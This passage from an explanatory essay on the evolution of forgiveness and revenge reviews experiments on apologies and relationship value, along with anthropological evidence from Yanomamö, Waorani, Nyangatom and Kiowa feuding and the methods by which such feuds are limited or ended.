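which is better than −3 as long as q is below two thirds. An apology that lowered the herder's estimate of q from 80 to 30 percent would raise the value of forgiving from −5.4 to 3.6. By McCullough and colleagues' definition, the herder who put up with a theft every season to keep the loan of a bull was tolerating the thefts and not forgiving them.

An apology takes little effort, so even an offender who plans to reoffend can make one. McCullough and colleagues therefore expect victims to look for signs of sincerity. People forgive more readily when the offender pays compensation or gives the victim a chance to harm him, and they judge people who blush after an offence to be more trustworthy. In some societies the parties to a quarrel surrender weapons when they make peace, which directly reduces the risk of further harm. Admitting guilt without remorse or compensation can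 make matters worse, because it mainly confirms that the offender acted on purpose and might do it again.

After a fight, many primates, as well as wolves and domestic dogs, make friendly contact with their opponent, and the two then fight less. They do this most often when the relationship is valuable to them, as with a relative, grooming partner or ally. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* explains that primatologists call this reconciliation and avoid the word "forgiveness" because they have no access to what the animals feel. The evidence therefore supports the idea that animals repair valuable relationships, but not the existence of a specific forgiveness system.

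### Tests on people who had been harmed

McCullough and different co-authors tested the proposal in *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans* (2014), which followed 337 people recently harmed by a friend, partner or other close associate. When the offender apologised, offered compensation or made a similar gesture, victims came to value the relationship more and to see less risk of further harm. Both changes were associated with faster forgiveness and less anger.

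If people weigh value against risk, they should be especially forgiving of offenders who are both valuable and safe, beyond the separate effects of value and safety. According to *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* (Billingsley and Losin, 2017), the three-week study of 337 victims didn't find this combined effect. Jeni Burnette and colleagues had found it in 2012 among more than 350 students in romantic relationships, and again when they asked more than 400 people online to think about associates who were more or less valuable and more or less exploitative. Value and risk evidently both matter, but it is unclear how people combine them.

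The 337 victims also weren't randomly assigned to receive apologies. The offenders who apologised may have been better friends to begin with, or victims who had already forgiven someone may then have decided that the friendship was worth more. Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, addressed this by controlling both how much the victim valued the offender and whether the offender apologised. About 970 people each shared personal information in a conversation with a stranger, and afterwards felt much closer to that person than to the other members of their group. Each then received an insulting review of an essay, either from the conversation partner or from another member, and either with or without an apology.

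People forgave more when the reviewer apologised, but an apology made less difference when it came from the conversation partner. This fits the idea that apologies work by making the offender seem more valuable, because a victim who already values the offender learns less from an apology. The design supports a causal explanation, which the earlier study's did not. But a rude review from someone the victim has just met is a mild offence, and the experiment manipulated the value of the relationship but not the risk of further harm. Forster and colleagues also warn that sixteen laboratories failed to reproduce an earlier finding that reminding people of their commitment to a partner makes them more forgiving.

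Other work suggests that the effects of different gestures add up. In a study of 61 people, Witvliet, Luna and colleagues (2020, *Apology and Restitution*) found that an apology and restitution each increased forgiveness independently, and each reduced activity in a muscle used for frowning. Billingsley, Forster and colleagues (2023, *Perceptions of relationship value and exploitation risk*) report that perceived relationship value and perceived exploitation risk both help to explain how an offender's messages after the harm affect forgiveness.

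In some experiments, however, people who cared more about others became more vengeful after an offence, though only if they had the time and self-control to think it over. Daniel Balliet and Tila Pronk, who describe these experiments in a comment on McCullough and colleagues' proposal, suggest that people who care a lot expect a lot in return. This fits the welfare tradeoff account, but it means that a valuable relationship can make an offence both worse and more worth forgiving, and the account doesn't predict which effect will be stronger.

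Even after an apology, a victim may have a reason to take revenge if other people know about the offence, because they may see forgiveness as a sign that he is easy to rob. A herder might well accept a neighbour's apology at home and still feel that he had to fight him in front of the village. McCullough and colleagues note that revenge would deter nothing if the offence had happened in complete privacy and the offender could convince the victim that he would never do it again. In some experiments, victims retaliated more when an audience had seen the provocation, especially if the audience told them that they looked weak, though not every experiment finds that an audience makes people punish more. Felson found in 1982 that when two men argued in the street, the presence of a third person doubled the chance that they would come to blows.

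## What feuding societies show about revenge and fitness

A herder has the most to lose from looking weak to his village in places where no police or courts will protect him. In such places, a murdered man's relatives often kill the murderer or someone close to him, and the second victim's relatives may then do the same. Anthropologists call this blood revenge, and a long exchange of such killings a feud. In feuding societies, researchers can count the children of men who killed and of men who didn't, a test that laboratory games can't offer.

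The desire for blood revenge is nearly universal. For their book *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched descriptions of 60 societies and found this desire in 57. They counted a society if it practised feuding or capital punishment, if an ethnographer recorded a single case, or even if people only spoke of wanting revenge. Their figure is therefore good evidence that the desire is widespread, but not that feuding is. In a 1992 study of 186 societies, Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton found that how legitimate people considered vengeance by a victim's kin varied from one society to another.

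Much of this revenge is taken regardless of intent. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that in many societies a victim's family may take revenge or demand payment even for an accident, and that the offender's whole family may suffer for it. Such revenge may deter carelessness, but it can't be a response to how little the offender cared about the victim.

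### What Yanomamö killers gained

The best-known attempt to measure how revenge killing affects reproduction is a study of the Yanomamö, who live in the rainforest of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil. *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (Chagnon 1988) draws on 23 years of research and covers 12 villages with 1,394 people. About 30 percent of deaths among men there were violent. Raiders usually attacked at dawn, shot one or two people and fled. Every raider who had shot an arrow into a victim then went through a purification ritual, so people knew who had killed. Chagnon compared the 137 living men who had performed the ritual with the 243 who had not.

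| Estimated age | Killers | Their wives (average) | Their children (average) | Other men | Their wives (average) | Their children (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 1.14 | 2.83 | 61 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| 41 and over | 75 | 2.09 | 6.99 | 46 | 1.17 | 4.19 |
| All | 137 | 1.63 | 4.91 | 243 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

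Killers had more wives and more children in every age group. Chagnon attributed the extra children mainly to the extra wives. Some killers took women by force, and others seemed more attractive to families arranging a marriage.

In the bottom row, killers have three times as many children as other men, but much of that difference is due to age. More than half of the killers were in the oldest group, compared with a fifth of the other men. If the other men had been as old as the killers, they would have averaged about 3.0 children, which reduces the ratio to about 1.6 to 1. Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, calculates the same ratio after leaving out men under 25, and objects that Chagnon repeatedly described the threefold difference as one between men of the same age.

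Age may also explain some of the remaining difference, because the oldest group spans about 33 years and the killers in it may have been older than the other men. If the men in that group averaged 50, the table implies that men gain 0.15 to 0.29 children a year from their mid-thirties on. Killers would then have to be 10 to 19 years older than the other men in the group to account for the whole gap of 2.8 children, which seems unlikely.

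Chagnon and the anthropologist Douglas Fry argued about this in 2008, in an exchange reprinted in Natural Born Nonkillers' *The discussion* (2011). Fry calculated that accounting for age alone removes 56 percent of the advantage Chagnon had reported. Chagnon replied that Fry had assumed an even spread of ages within each group, whereas he himself had estimated ages by eye, mostly in round numbers. He also doubted that killers and other men in the same group differed greatly in age, but he did not give their average ages, which would have settled the matter.

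Headmen are harder to correct for because, according to Chagnon's 1988 article, they had all killed, and they usually have several wives. When he left out the 13 headmen in 1989, killers still had significantly more children than other men, except among those aged 31 to 40. Fry's most generous correction for age and headmen together removed killers' advantage entirely, but it relied on an earlier census with 20 headmen, and Chagnon rejected the comparison.

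It isn't clear that headmen should be left out. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* argues that if a man practically has to kill to become a headman, leaving headmen out hides one way killing benefits him. But headmen also come from large families, which may bring them both wives and a duty to lead raids. Chagnon found that killers in general did not come disproportionately from large families. The three largest descent groups contained 49.4 percent of the population and 48.9 percent of the killers.

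The most serious gap is that Chagnon counted only living men. If many men die trying to become killers, counting only survivors makes the strategy look more successful than it is. The killers' advantage in the age-adjusted averages would disappear if 38 percent of the men who set out to kill died childless as a result. Chagnon considered this problem in 1988. Of 15 people whom raiders had recently killed, four were women and nine were men under 30, and he thought few of them had ever killed anyone. This is some evidence that killers were not especially likely to be killed, but young men who died on their first raid would not have killed anyone either.

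Even if killers did have a reproductive advantage, that would not show that revenge caused it. Most of them had taken part in only one killing, and 15 men had shot one of the victims, so a man could count as a killer without being especially vengeful. Chagnon wrote that he couldn't tell how much of the killers' reproductive success came from their readiness to avenge relatives. Killers had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men had, but Chagnon pointed out that a killer's whole family would share any protection he provided, so comparing individuals would not reveal it.

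One case he describes does suggest that a reputation for retaliating protects a group. In 1965, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people, and for about a year his people were too demoralised to retaliate. They took refuge with neighbours, who correctly judged that they wouldn't fight back and took some of their women. The group regained its independence only after it began raiding again.

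### Why Waorani warriors did worse

In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) tried to repeat the test without the problems of age and missing men. The Waorani numbered about 500 when missionaries first made peaceful contact with them in 1958, and they may have had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. The researchers interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors, some of whom were dead. They ranked the men by how many raids each had joined.

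*Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009) reports that more aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and that their wives and children didn't live longer. Fewer of the aggressive men's children survived to reproductive age. *Singing to the Plants* (2009) adds that the most zealous warriors did worse in every age category.

These data also have weaknesses. The elders were recalling raids from as far back as 1917, though their accounts overlapped a good deal; according to the University of Utah, researchers consolidated 550 reports into 49 separate raids. SAR's *Waorani Warfare*, an account of the team's 2011 seminar, lists other problems. Two of the 95 men had killed far more people than anyone else and may have influenced the overall result. The first analysis also left out raids on outsiders, which made up perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the total and were especially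 dangerous because outsiders usually had guns.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who hadn't, whereas Beckerman and colleagues compared warriors who had raided more with those who had raided less. A man who joins one raid might do better than a man who joins none or ten. In a reply to Ferguson, Chagnon similarly suggested that moderately violent men do best.

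### Whether peaceful intervals explain the difference

Beckerman and colleagues proposed that the timing of revenge matters. Yanamomö wars had pauses in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani had "no tradition of standing down" and tried to wipe out the other side. They sometimes attacked over events from their grandparents' time. The Yanomamö population had grown for two centuries despite its wars, while the Waorani seemed to be killing themselves off.

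The idea works arithmetically. Suppose a warrior's extra marriages give him 0.2 more surviving children in each year of peace, and enemy raids leave him with 0.3 fewer in each year of war. Over 20 years, he gains 2 children if 16 years are peaceful, loses 2 if only 8 are, and breaks even if 12 are.

But almost any difference between two societies could explain a difference in their results, and these two also differed in population and in how the researchers measured aggression. The difference in customs is also smaller than it sounds. In one of Chagnon's cases, villagers were still raiding their headman's killers ten years after his death, although the killers by then lived nearly four days' walk away. The oldest Waorani remembered periods of peace in their youth, before some four decades of almost continuous raiding. A better test might therefore be to compare Waorani warriors who lived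 through calmer periods with those who did not, an analysis the team planned in 2011.

The pauses may also have had nothing to do with customs of revenge. Ferguson argues that Yanomamö wars broke out when missions and other outsiders changed who could get steel tools, and that people used revenge to justify attacks they had other reasons to make. He says that killings usually went unavenged in the area Chagnon studied. Traditions of Conflict finds it plausible that steel tools increased the violence, but objects to explaining nearly all of it that way, since revenge raids are common in societies worldwide.

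A third society provides limited evidence that time matters. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men of the Nyangatom, East African herders who raid their neighbours for livestock. Among the 91 younger men, those who had raided more in the past three years did not have more wives or children. Among the 29 elders, the 11 whom others remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest.

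The delay may occur because young raiders have to give captured animals to older relatives, and only later can they claim animals back to pay for a marriage. A raider therefore has to live long enough to benefit. But these men raided mainly for cattle, so the study provides little evidence about revenge, and like Chagnon's, it includes only men who survived.

### How people limit and end feuds

Most Yanomamö quarrels end without killing. Men pound each other's chests or fight with clubs, and they normally mean to kill only when they shoot arrows. Once raiding starts, though, they have few rules about whom to attack. Raiders make an effigy of the man they most want to kill, but usually shoot the first man they meet. Chagnon notes that many other societies specify which relatives must avenge a death and which of the killer's relatives they may attack. But a Yanomamö man with close relatives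 in the enemy village can stay out of a raid without shame.

Some societies replace the revenge killing with a lesser injury. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, describe the makarrata, a ceremony the Yolngu of Australia sometimes held after a killing. The killer's clan ran across a clearing while the victim's clan threw spears with the heads removed. The killer then ran too, facing spears with their heads on. Finally, the killer's group danced up to the victim's clan, and a member of that clan speared the killer through the thighs. This gave the victim's clan public revenge without causing another death to avenge.

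Payment can also replace revenge, and it can deter just as well. When the herder beat the man who stole his goat, the thief ended at −2 and the herder at −5. If the thief instead hands over goods worth 4, he still ends at −2, but the herder ends at +2. The Mentawai of Indonesia divide such payments into a replacement for the victim's loss and an extra penalty. The replacement alone would leave a thief no worse off than if he had never stolen.

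A thief has little reason to pay unless refusing would be worse for him, so the system depends on the victim's readiness to take revenge. If the herder asks for 3, the thief ends at −1 and the herder at +1, and both prefer this to a beating.

Fitouchi and Singh tested the idea that justice in small societies serves mainly to restore relations between victim and offender, by satisfying the victim without provoking the offender to retaliate. They coded 91 offences among the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains, from accounts that older people gave an ethnographer in 1935. Nearly half were cases of adultery or wife-stealing.

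| What happened after an offence | Share of the 91 cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody punished the offender | 43.9 percent |
| The victim punished the offender | 29.7 percent |
| The victim's kin punished the offender | 16.5 percent |
| Third parties punished the offender | 6.6 percent |
| Third parties tried to make peace | 37.4 percent |
| The victim received compensation | 25.3 percent |

Third parties punished six offences and threatened to punish two more. Seven of these eight offences, such as murder or treason, endangered the whole tribe. Third parties were much more active as peacemakers, especially when violence had begun. They intervened in 17 of the 23 cases that had turned into fights and in 17 of the 65 that had not.

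Often a religious leader brought the angrier side a pipe, and smoking it meant swearing to take no further revenge. The ritual left open who had been right, so neither side lost face by accepting. People accepted the pipe in 14 of the 17 cases where it was offered, and only two men in the sample broke the oath.

These results count against the theory that people punish mainly to enforce their group's rules, at least for private quarrels. They only partly support Fitouchi and Singh's theory, which predicts that people will prefer compensation to simply hurting the offender. The Kiowa hurt or penalised offenders in 46 percent of cases and compensated victims in 25 percent. Compensation is far more common elsewhere. Fitouchi and Singh cite a study of village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, which found that compensation followed 98 percent of offences.

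Feuds can also end because both sides are exhausted. Ferguson quotes the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, who recalled that raiding stopped in his youth after the fiercest warriors on both sides had died. The survivors said they were tired of mourning and began to trade with each other, which gave them a relationship worth keeping. The anthropologist Bruce Albert, Kopenawa's co-author, adds that missionaries had arrived by then and epidemics had killed much of the population.

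Missionaries took 14 years to end raiding among the Waorani, and it did not end for good. According to Guernica's *Ordinary Justice*, one village held a peace ceremony in 2014 after a court dismissed a case against 17 Waorani men accused of killing members of another Waorani family group.

Some people caught up in feuds want an outside power to end them. In 1987 Chagnon met a young Yanomamö man who had discovered that police and laws existed while training as a nurse in the territorial capital. Many of his relatives had died violently, others had killed in return, and he was afraid that someone would take revenge on him. He asked the governor to send law and police to the Yanomamö so that they could stop fighting wars of revenge.
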